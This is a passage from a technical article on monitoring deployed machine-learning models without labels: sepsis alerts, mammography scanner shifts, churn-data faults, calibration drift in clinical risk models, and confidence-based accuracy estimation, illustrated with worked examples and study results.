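Before the shift, both hospitals flag the same 110 patients. Afterwards, the hospital with the threshold of 6 catches 50% more sepsis cases and has four times as many false alarms, while neither number changes at the other hospital. The AUROC stays the same at both because adding 2 points to every score doesn't change the ranking of patients. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would show a gap of 71 percentage points between the old and new score distributions at both hospitals, so it would give the same drift warning at each.

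This also limits what anyone can infer from the 2020 alerts. The same rise in alerts could have come from patients whose scores moved from 5 to 7 or from an equal number whose scores moved from 2 to 40.

### New scanners and realigned scores

In the sepsis case the patients changed, but in medical imaging the scores can shift with the same patients because a hospital buys a new machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss breast screening programme, which used machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. At the best single threshold, 23, the model flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips ones.

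The women screened on the Philips machines did not have less cancer. Radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 mammograms there and 5.3 on the Siemens machines. At the single threshold the model missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, but only 2 of 62 on the Siemens images. Separate thresholds of 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens cut the total number of flagged mammograms by almost a third. Even so, the model still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. The supplier had trained it mostly on images from other makers' machines, and moving a threshold cannot repair scores that separate the cancers badly in the first place. (The numbers of cancers are small, and Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to test them.)

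Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose realigning the scores instead. Their method needs no labels and has three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores for a reference set, usually the cases on which the developers chose the threshold, and for a sample of cases from the new scanner.
2. Compute the cumulative distribution of each set, meaning the share of cases at or below every score, and fit a curve that maps one onto the other.
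3. Replace each new score by the reference score with the same rank. A case that scores higher than 90% of the cases from the new scanner gets the score that exceeds 90% of the reference cases.

In the numerical example, realignment would turn 4, 7 and 22 back into 2, 5 and 20, and the threshold of 6 would work as before. The ranking stays the same, so realignment cannot change the AUROC.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a model to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity equals specificity (the share of healthy cases that the model does not flag). They then applied it to images from three other makers' scanners. The AUROC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. On the scanner with the largest shift, realignment raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 1.30 to 1.65. On the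 other two, it hardly changed the sum but restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

About 250 cases from a new scanner were enough. The method also kept the balance steady in simulations where a hospital gradually replaced its scanner or a software update suddenly sharpened the images. Each scanner had its own correction, recalculated every week from the previous two weeks of scores.

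### When the mix of patients changes too

Realignment forces the new scores into the old distribution, so it assumes that the mix of sick and healthy cases has stayed about the same. This is reasonable for screening programmes that invite similar women every year, but it would have been a bad assumption for sepsis in 2020. Realignment would have brought the share of patients with an alert back from 21% to 9%, cutting daily alerts from 1,363 to about 620. Some 740 patients a day would have lost their alert, and the method could not have identified which of them had sepsis.

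Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured this harm in models that decide whether a cell in a breast tumour is dividing. The images came from three scanners, one of which the models had not seen in training. One correction kept the share of cells classified as dividing the same as on the old scanners, which is equivalent to realignment when there is only one threshold. The other matched the small model's scores to those of a larger, more robust model on the same new images.

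The two corrections gave similar results when dividing cells were about as common as before. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.002 for one small model and 0.019 for another. When Gao and colleagues changed the share of dividing cells to 20% or 60%, the correction based on the old scanners scored 0.061 to 0.083 lower than the other. Methods that make the opposite assumption, that only the base rate has changed, failed even without such a change. On one scanner, they estimated that 4% to 9% of the cells were dividing, when the true share was 35%.

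The larger model helps because it classifies the same cells as the small one, so its answers reflect any real change in the mix. Human readers can serve the same purpose. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model at 12 British screening sites without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds on images from about 2016. In the first weeks of use, the model flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services involved, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The model's AUROC was 0.98, as high as in the older data.

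After about two weeks they raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the model's flag rate within two percentage points of the human reader's. That worked at one service, where the model then flagged 6.7% and the reader 4.7%. At the other, the model still flagged 10%, compared with the reader's 4.7%. New equipment was probably part of the cause. In the older data, the model flagged 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on its predecessor. But the human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the thresholds changed, so even this comparison does not isolate the machine's effect.

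Another way to allow for patient mix is to use what is known about the patients to predict how many positive results to expect. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues do this for chest X-ray models in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), using patients' age and sex, and they acknowledge that these two factors may not capture all the variation. In 2020, correcting for age and sex would have missed the main change, a new disease.

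Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic realignment when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that somebody can investigate. In a later paper, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) try to identify the cause without labels. Their method compares the scores with those from a reference set, and separately compares the images, using a neural network that learned general image features without diagnostic labels. If either comparison finds a shift, the method estimates the new frequency of disease, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares again. If the images no longer differ from the reference set, the cause was a change in how common the disease is. If they still differ, the equipment or the patients have changed, and a further check on the scores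 shows whether the frequency of disease has changed as well.

With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified a change in disease frequency 95% of the time and a combination of both kinds of change 85% of the time. On 250 mammography exams, comparing scores alone detected only 25% of equipment changes, while most comparisons of image features detected at least 80%. All these tests used artificial mixtures of existing images, and none changed the relation between an image and its diagnosis. If such a change also altered the images, as COVID-19 altered chest X-rays, the method would label it as one of the kinds of shift it can identify.

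### The sepsis model since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a logistic regression, and hospitals can tune it on data from their past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The original model has continued to perform poorly at some sites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, with alerts at Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

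The new version ranks patients better than the original. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, although every site had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if its scores were as low as Michigan's.

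False alerts also remain a problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts, with a threshold of 25. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Both studies used data from 2023 or later, so neither tested the new version on a change of patients as abrupt as the one in 2020.

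## Customer churn: a higher base rate or a data fault

In the sepsis and mammography cases, the scores shifted because the patients or the machines had changed. Scores can also shift because the records are wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues examine this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), using public data from the music-streaming service KKBOX. The model predicts churn, meaning that a customer stops paying. Seven days before a subscription expires, it scores the chance that the user will not renew within 30 days after expiry, so the label arrives 37 days after the score.

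Several of the model's inputs measure how much each user has listened recently. If these numbers fall and the predicted risk of leaving rises, users may really be listening less. Less active users leave more often, so the true rate of leaving will rise too, and the company should expect to lose customers. Another possible cause is a failed join, in which the software that prepares the inputs fails to match some users to their listening records by a shared identifier. The software fills in zero for every user it can't match, which lowers the recorded activity in the same way, but those users are listening as much as before and are no more likely to leave. In that case, the company should repair the software.

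Data faults are common. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who run models at banks, online shops and technology firms. Faulty data was the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. In six sessions, teams tracked the distribution of predictions, the main signal they watched. One team saw its scores shift, with more false positives in some customer groups and more missed cases in others, and traced the problem to an outage in a system that supplied the data. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Participants found it easy to see that a metric had moved, but one said the difficulty is that metrics "naturally go up or down".

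### Two estimates, each suited to one cause

An analyst without labels for current users can try to estimate the model's performance from older users whose labels have arrived. Leest and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

Reweighting (also called importance weighting) changes how much each user in the old data counts. A user's weight is the current share of users with the same inputs divided by their share in the old data. If the share of users with no recent listening has gone from 10% to 20%, each such user in the old data counts twice. The analyst computes the model's performance on the weighted group. With many inputs, exact matches are too rare to count, so the analyst trains a second classifier to distinguish old records from new ones and derives the weights from its probabilities. The estimate is right if users with the same recorded inputs are as likely to leave as before,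 so reweighting suits covariate shift.

Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones so that the total distance between paired records is as small as possible, then gives each new record the label of the old one. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, use it for changes such as dirt on a camera lens, which alters the picture but not the object photographed. They prove that if the change alters the chance of any outcome by at most ε, the estimated loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is wrong by at most 2ε. In their tests with simulated camera damage, more than 85% of the transferred labels were correct.

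Leest and colleagues simulated a real drop in activity by sampling less active users more often. They simulated a join failure by setting the activity inputs to zero for a random half of the users. They then combined the two. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score over 30 runs.

| Method | Real drop in activity | Join failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
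| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Assuming that F1 has not changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Reweighting was almost exact for the real drop, but under the join failure it did worse than assuming no change. It gave extra weight to users in the older data who had really stopped listening, and these users left much more often than the active users whose records now showed zeros. Optimal transport was the best method under the join failure but very poor under the real drop, because it matched newly inactive users with active users in the older data and gave them those users' labels, which were mostly "stayed".

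When churn rose and the join failed together, assuming that F1 had not changed gave a better estimate than either method. This was probably luck, because the two effects on F1 may have partly cancelled. A higher churn rate tends to raise F1, since more of the flagged users leave, while the join failure lowers it.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Neither method is designed for a base-rate shift, but in that case the share of flagged cases is enough to estimate the new base rate. The model flags a certain share of the cases that have the outcome (the true positive rate, or sensitivity) and a smaller share of those that don't (the false positive rate). These two rates depend only on the inputs within each class, which a base-rate shift leaves unchanged. If p is the new base rate,

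flagged share = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the flu example from the first section, a cough can serve as the flag, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. When 24% of the population has a cough, p = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the true share of people with flu.

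The analyst can then correct every score by multiplying its odds by the same factor:

[p / (1 − p)] / [old base rate / (1 − old base rate)]

The formula is less reliable for weak models because dividing by the small difference between the two rates magnifies any sampling error in the flagged share. If the rates are equal, the formula has no solution.

Epidemiologists used a similar estimator in the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the idea to any number of classes and to modern models with very many inputs, under the name black-box shift estimation. For each class i that the model can predict, there is one equation:

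share of cases predicted as i = Σ P(predicted i | true class j) × new frequency of class j

The sum runs over all true classes j. The probabilities come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class, which the developers compute on labelled data. With ten classes there are ten equations and ten unknown frequencies, and a computer solves them by inverting the matrix. The method uses only the model's predictions, so it also works for a model that is biased or badly calibrated. It needs three assumptions:

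- The inputs typical of each class have not changed.
- Every class in the new data also occurred in the training data. COVID-19 would have broken this assumption for a model that classified lung infections in early 2020.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. If a model predicts bronchitis and pneumonia equally often for patients with either disease, no calculation can recover the frequency of each.

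Under these assumptions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predictions have changed, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the predictions is a valid test for a base-rate shift. This is the strongest theoretical case for watching scores, but it assumes that nothing else has changed. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the model suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. They suspect that the true rate is higher still, because a model trained when a disease was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

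*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the scores themselves, and traces the method to earlier work by Saerens and colleagues. The analyst guesses the new base rate, corrects all the scores for it, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This treats the model's scores as true probabilities, so they must be well calibrated.

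Lipton and colleagues also repeat a rule for choosing between the two kinds of shift. A base-rate shift is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is plausible when the inputs cause the outcome. Churn does not clearly fit either. Boredom may cause a user both to stop listening and to cancel, but a user may also cancel because a bill arrives for a service they no longer use. Under covariate shift or real concept drift, estimating the class frequencies is harder and often requires further assumptions or knowledge of the field, according to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

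### Three causes of the same scores

The two-group example from the first section shows how much depends on these assumptions. Group A (80% of cases) scored 0.1, group B (20%) scored 0.9, and the model flagged only group B. Of 1,000 cases, 260 had the outcome, 180 of them in group B, so the true positive rate was 69.2%. Of the 740 cases without the outcome, 20 were in group B, so the false positive rate was 2.7%.

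Suppose the flagged share has now risen from 20% to 30.7%. The population stability index is only 0.06, below even the 0.1 warning level, although the number of flagged cases has grown by half. At least three things could have happened:

- **Changed mix.** Group B has grown to 30.7% of cases, and each group has the same true rate as before.
- **Base-rate shift.** The outcome has become more common. The formula gives p = (0.307 − 0.027) / (0.692 − 0.027) = 42%.
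- **Data fault.** The software records 10.7% of all cases as group B although they belong to group A.

| | At the start | Changed mix | Base-rate shift | Data fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases scored 0.9 | 20% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| True frequency of the outcome | 26% | 34.6% | 42.1% | 26% |
| True rate among cases scored 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 18.7% | 10% |
| True rate among cases scored 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
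| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 85.5% | 81.4% |

The recorded inputs and the scores are identical in the last three columns, so any method that uses only these gives the same answer for all three. Reweighting estimates an accuracy of 90%, the base-rate formula 85.5%, and optimal transport 81.4%. Each estimate is exactly right for one cause and wrong for the other two, and collecting more unlabelled cases would not change this.

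The right response also depends on the cause. If the mix has changed, the model needs no correction. After a base-rate shift, the odds correction moves the scores from 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.19 and 0.95, the new true rates. Neither score crosses the threshold of 0.5, so the model flags the same cases and accuracy stays at 85.5%. The correction would change decisions only if the threshold lay between 0.10 and 0.19 or between 0.90 and 0.95.

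Applying the same correction after a data fault would raise group B's score to 0.95, although only 62% of the cases recorded as group B have the outcome. Retraining would also be a mistake, because a model trained on the faulty records would learn a score of 0.62 for group B, which would be wrong once somebody repaired the fault.

### Using inputs and scores together

Most models have more than one input, and different causes can affect those inputs differently. If flu becomes more common, coughs, fevers and aches should all become more common, each by an amount predictable from the new base rate. A failed join affects only the columns from one table. One team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups used this idea informally, acting on a shift only when several signals moved together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions.

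The method that Roschewitz and colleagues developed for medical images, described in the previous section, tests the base-rate explanation by adjusting for the new frequency of disease and checking whether the images still differ. It needs both the scores and the images because comparing either one alone misses changes that the other would reveal. Comparing scores detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women in a set of chest X-rays, while comparing image features detected, on average, fewer than half of the changes in disease frequency.

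With 500 images, the method correctly identified a base-rate shift 85% of the time. But it classes both a change in the patients and a change in the equipment as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues say that separating the two would require other information, such as records of patients' age and sex. This distinction matters to the streaming company, which needs to know whether its users have changed or only its records of them. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that a base-rate correction can badly damage calibration if the cause was covariate shift.

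*WATCH* (2025) proposes running two monitors in parallel, one that tracks the model's performance and requires labels, and one that tracks only the inputs. Under its rule, alarms from both indicate a severe covariate shift, and an alarm from the performance monitor alone indicates a change in P(Y|X). A join failure would probably set off both monitors, since it changes the recorded inputs and makes the predictions worse. A team following the rule would then diagnose covariate shift and might retrain the model instead of repairing the table.

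### Reproducing the fault on labelled records

Leest and colleagues therefore look for evidence outside the inputs and scores. The software that prepares the inputs can log whether each join succeeded, how old the listening data was, and which version of the code did the calculation. These logs can reveal a fault directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the current logs with those from the reference period to find what has changed. For example, a join may now fail for half of all users.
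2. Damage the older, labelled records in the same way, by setting the activity inputs to zero for a random half of the users.
3. Reweight these records to match the current users, using only information that the fault has not affected, such as age and country, or the inputs of users whose join succeeded.
4. Run the model on the damaged, reweighted records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

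The result is an estimate of the model's current performance. To estimate how much a repair would improve it, the analyst repeats the calculation without the fault and takes the difference. In the two-group example, a log showing that the software had misrecorded 107 of every 1,000 cases would be enough to identify the data fault as the cause, out of the three possibilities.

The tests covered churn, taxi journeys, loan defaults and twelve benchmark data sets, and added simulated faults to real data in which the population also changed. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score for churn. The first kind of fault makes values go missing, the second delays the listening data by one or two weeks, and the third changes how the software calculates an input.

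| Fault | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport | Reproducing both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.068 |
| Out-of-date values | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| Changed calculation | 0.113 | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.076 |

The new method was the most accurate in all three rows, though an error of about 0.07 is still large for a team deciding whether to switch a model off. Reproducing only the fault or only the change in users gave worse estimates. But for loan defaults with missing values, assuming that F1 had not changed gave a smaller error (0.029) than the new method (0.034).

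The method estimated the value of a repair more accurately in every comparison when it also reweighted the users. Leest and colleagues illustrate why with twelve weeks of churn predictions and five overlapping faults. In week 6 the join to the user-profile table failed for many users, but repairing it would have made little difference to F1. In week 9 the most valuable repair was reversing an update that had changed the units of money amounts. The method identified this repair when it reweighted the users, but without reweighting it estimated that the repair would slightly lower F1. A team that ranked faults by how much the data changed would have set the wrong priorities.

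These tests were easier than real monitoring because the faults were simulated and, in the main experiments, the method had complete information about which ones were present. In a harder test with four faults at once, the method still beat plain reweighting when it had information about only one of them. It cannot account for changes that neither the logs nor the unaffected inputs reveal. In week 8 of the churn example, the estimate missed a sharp fall in F1. The churn rate had nearly doubled in a week, and F1 would have fallen even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. The company would have learned of the problem only once its labels arrived.

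### Classifiers built on hosted language models

A company whose classifier runs on another firm's language model usually has no access to such logs, and the provider may change the model itself. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a replacement for its content-moderation classifier with newly calibrated probabilities, so a threshold chosen for the old scores may flag a different share of the same posts. Some changes come without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, though they could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or only the system that runs it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026),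 93% of the proposals being graded kept the same score when one version of Mistral-Small was replaced with the next. A user can catch such changes by rescoring a fixed set of cases, since any systematic difference must then come from the provider's side. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), rescoring 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100 essays.

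## Clinical risk models: calibration drift and accuracy estimated from scores

Hospitals often treat a risk score as a probability. A ward might examine every patient whose predicted risk of kidney injury is above 20%, expecting about one in five patients with a score near 20% to develop it. If the scores lose their calibration, the ward will examine too many patients or too few, even if the model still ranks patients correctly.

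If scores are calibrated, a team without labels can use them to estimate the model's accuracy. Several methods do this, and in favourable tests their estimates come within a percentage point of the true accuracy. But the methods rely on calibration or a similar assumption, which nobody can check without labels.

### How to measure calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of cases that had the outcome divided by the number the model predicted. The predicted number is the sum of all the scores. A ratio below 1 means that the model predicted too many cases.

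Two other measures come from a regression of the outcome on the score. The analyst converts each score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and fits the line

log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, the model overstates every risk. If the slope is below 1, the scores are too extreme, so that patients with very high scores are less at risk than the model predicts and patients with very low scores are more at risk. (Some analysts compute the intercept separately, holding the slope at 1, so that it measures only the average error.)

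Suppose a model gives 900 patients a score of 0.2 and another 900 a score of 0.8, and both scores match the true risks at first. The table shows two ways the true risks might then change while every patient's score stays the same.

| | At the start | True odds halve | True rates move towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate among patients scoring 0.2 | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| True rate among patients scoring 0.8 | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
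| Expected cases | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Observed cases | 900 | 700 | 900 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Intercept | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The odds might halve because the hospital has become better at preventing the condition. The model then predicts 200 cases too many, but its AUROC hardly changes, because patients scoring 0.8 are still much more likely to have the condition than patients scoring 0.2. When the rates move towards 50%, the predicted total still matches the number of cases, so the observed-to-expected ratio stays at 1 and only the calibration slope shows the problem.

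Calibration can also fail because the scores move while the risks stay the same. If a change in the hospital's records pushed scores of 0.2 down to 0.06 and scores of 0.8 up to 0.94, the calibration slope would drop to 0.5 but the AUROC would stay at 0.80. A score monitor would detect this change, but it would miss both of those in the table.

### Calibration in hospitals over several years

Minne and colleagues reported in 2012 that the performance of an intensive-care mortality model had changed over time. A 2017 study by Davis and colleagues examined calibration drift in regression and machine-learning models of kidney injury. Each study used a single data set. Two recent studies cover several models at once.

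Kopanitsa (*Validation is not enough*, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C helps outpatient clinics with a diagnosis, and System D uses scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study, so any change in performance came from the patients, the data or the way staff worked.

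| | AUROC before deployment | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later | Intercept, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| System C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.17 |
| System D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | −0.19 |

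In the first six months, the AUROC of Systems A and B fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed this change. By the later period the errors were large. If the intercept and slope come from the same regression, a patient to whom System A gave a score of 0.9 had a risk of about 77%, and a patient with a score of 0.05 had a risk of about 8%.

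Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. This fits Systems A and B well, but System D less well. System D's AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still within the margin of error.

Kopanitsa then compared the slope with six possible warning signs. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, while changes in patients' demographics had no clear association in any of them. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished paperwork. These associations cannot show that the gaps caused the drift. Kopanitsa also recommends monitoring the distribution of scores, but it was not one of the six signs, so the comparison does not show whether a score shift would have given a warning.

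The labels may also have distorted the analysis. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the label is negative and the model appears to have overstated the risk. Kopanitsa discusses this problem in general terms. It could explain part of the results, because Systems A and B, whose intercepts fell the most, are the two that prompt staff to act. Retraining on such labels would teach the model to score patients like these as low-risk.

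Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis using about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals. They trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018, fixed the alert thresholds, and applied the models to data up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly in any of the six combinations of hospital and condition, but alerts became more frequent at the community hospital.

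| Community hospital | Kidney injury, 2018 | Kidney injury, 2021 | Delirium, 2018 | Delirium, 2021 | Sepsis, 2018 | Sepsis, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 14.6% | 17.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 22.4% | 26.6% | 10.8% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.956 |

Kidney-injury alerts increased by about a fifth, and so did kidney injuries. The kidney-injury model's calibration curves stayed stable, so its scores had mostly followed a real change. Sepsis alerts increased by 45%, although sepsis was no more common, and that model's calibration curves drifted for higher-risk patients. Delirium alerts also grew faster than delirium, and the delirium model's calibration drifted too. As with the sepsis alerts of spring 2020, it was impossible to tell from the counts alone which increase was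 justified.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that the additional alerts came from longer patient records, which contain more observations. But the number of alerts barely changed at the other hospital, a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes, where records also became longer. New coding habits may explain the calibration drift. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from diagnosis codes that staff enter at discharge, while the labels for kidney injury followed a fixed rule. The apparent rates of sepsis and delirium could therefore have changed without any change in the patients.

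They also calculated net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones at a discount that depends on the threshold. At the sepsis threshold of 2.67%, a false alert subtracts about a thirty-sixth of what a correct one adds. Even if all the additional sepsis alerts in 2021 were false, they would cancel out about 1.5 correct alerts per 1,000 patients, and about 17 per 1,000 patients had sepsis, so it is unsurprising that net benefit did not change significantly. Nurses who have to answer 45% more alerts may give false alerts more weight.

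### How scores become an estimate of accuracy

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe a method called confidence-based performance estimation. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes an open-source monitoring tool that uses it. The method treats each score as the probability that the case has the outcome and fills in the confusion matrix with expected numbers:

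- expected true positives = sum of s over the flagged cases
- expected false positives = sum of (1 − s) over the flagged cases
- expected false negatives = sum of s over the cases not flagged
- expected true negatives = sum of (1 − s) over the cases not flagged

Accuracy, precision and other measures follow from these four numbers. In the two-group example from the first section, the model flagged the 200 cases in group B, which scored 0.9, and not the 800 cases in group A, which scored 0.1. The expected numbers are 180 true positives, 20 false positives, 80 false negatives and 720 true negatives. Accuracy is (180 + 720) / 1,000 = 90%, precision is 180 / 200 = 90%, and the model catches 180 / 260 = 69% of positive cases. All three estimates were correct at the start, and calculating them required no new labels.

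The method also gives a margin of error. If each flagged case has the outcome with a probability equal to its score, independently of the others, the number of true positives follows a known distribution. For 200 cases that score 0.9, the number falls between about 172 and 188 in 95% of samples, so precision lies between 86% and 94%. In simulations with calibrated scores, such intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They account only for chance, not for errors in the scores.

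Three related methods estimate only accuracy. They use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A score of 0.1 therefore means a confidence of 0.9 that the case does not have the outcome.

**Average confidence** takes the mean confidence as the estimate of accuracy. With two classes, this gives the same number as the confusion matrix above.

**Difference of confidences** corrects for a model that was already overconfident in the reference window:

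estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (reference average confidence − new average confidence)

If a model was 90% accurate with an average confidence of 95% on the reference data, and its average confidence on new data is 91%, its estimated accuracy on the new data is 86%. This assumes that the model is still overconfident by five points. An earlier version of the method trains a regression on artificially altered copies of the data to learn how accuracy falls as confidence falls.

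**Average thresholded confidence** sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was 90% accurate, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of reference cases exceed, for example 0.6. If 84% of new cases exceed 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The method requires the share of cases above the threshold to stay equal to the accuracy, even if the model gets some of those cases wrong.

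### How close the estimates came

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence and tested it on images and text. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four of their tests, after they calibrated each model on reference data.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
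|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures collected in other ways | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, kinds not seen in training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, kinds not seen in training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Calibrating on the reference data reduced the error of average confidence on the ImageNet pictures from 18.1 points to 6.0. The thresholded method was best in all four tests, but its estimates were still too inaccurate to be much use when the new data contained kinds of animal or object that were missing from the model's training data.

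The ranking was different on tabular data. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, simulated covariate shift by increasing the share of cases that were hard to classify. They tested seven types of model on windows of 500 predictions. With calibrated scores and a straight boundary between the classes, the average error was 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for difference of confidences and 4.9 for average thresholded confidence.

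With a circular boundary, the errors rose to 4.2, 4.3 and 12.6 points. Most of the increase for average confidence and difference of confidences came from two simple models that could not represent a circle. One was logistic regression, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 52% as the share of hard cases rose from 20% to 60%. The accuracy estimated from its average confidence was still about 79%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.1 to 27 points. P(Y|X) did not change in this simulation, so covariate shift alone can break calibration.

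The tests of confidence-based performance estimation used eight real data sets, each with a second part drawn from a different population. For all eight, the estimated accuracy on cases like those in training was within 0.41 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. The table shows the results for the changed populations in five of the data sets, in percentages and percentage points.

| Data set | True accuracy | Error of estimate | True precision | Error of estimate | Calibration error |
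|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 96.2 | 0.1 | 77.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 62.5 | 1.9 | 65.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Income | 81.3 | 1.7 | 82.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Hypertension | 60.4 | 6.2 | 75.3 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 58.6 | 31.6 | 51.3 | 37.5 | 31.9 |

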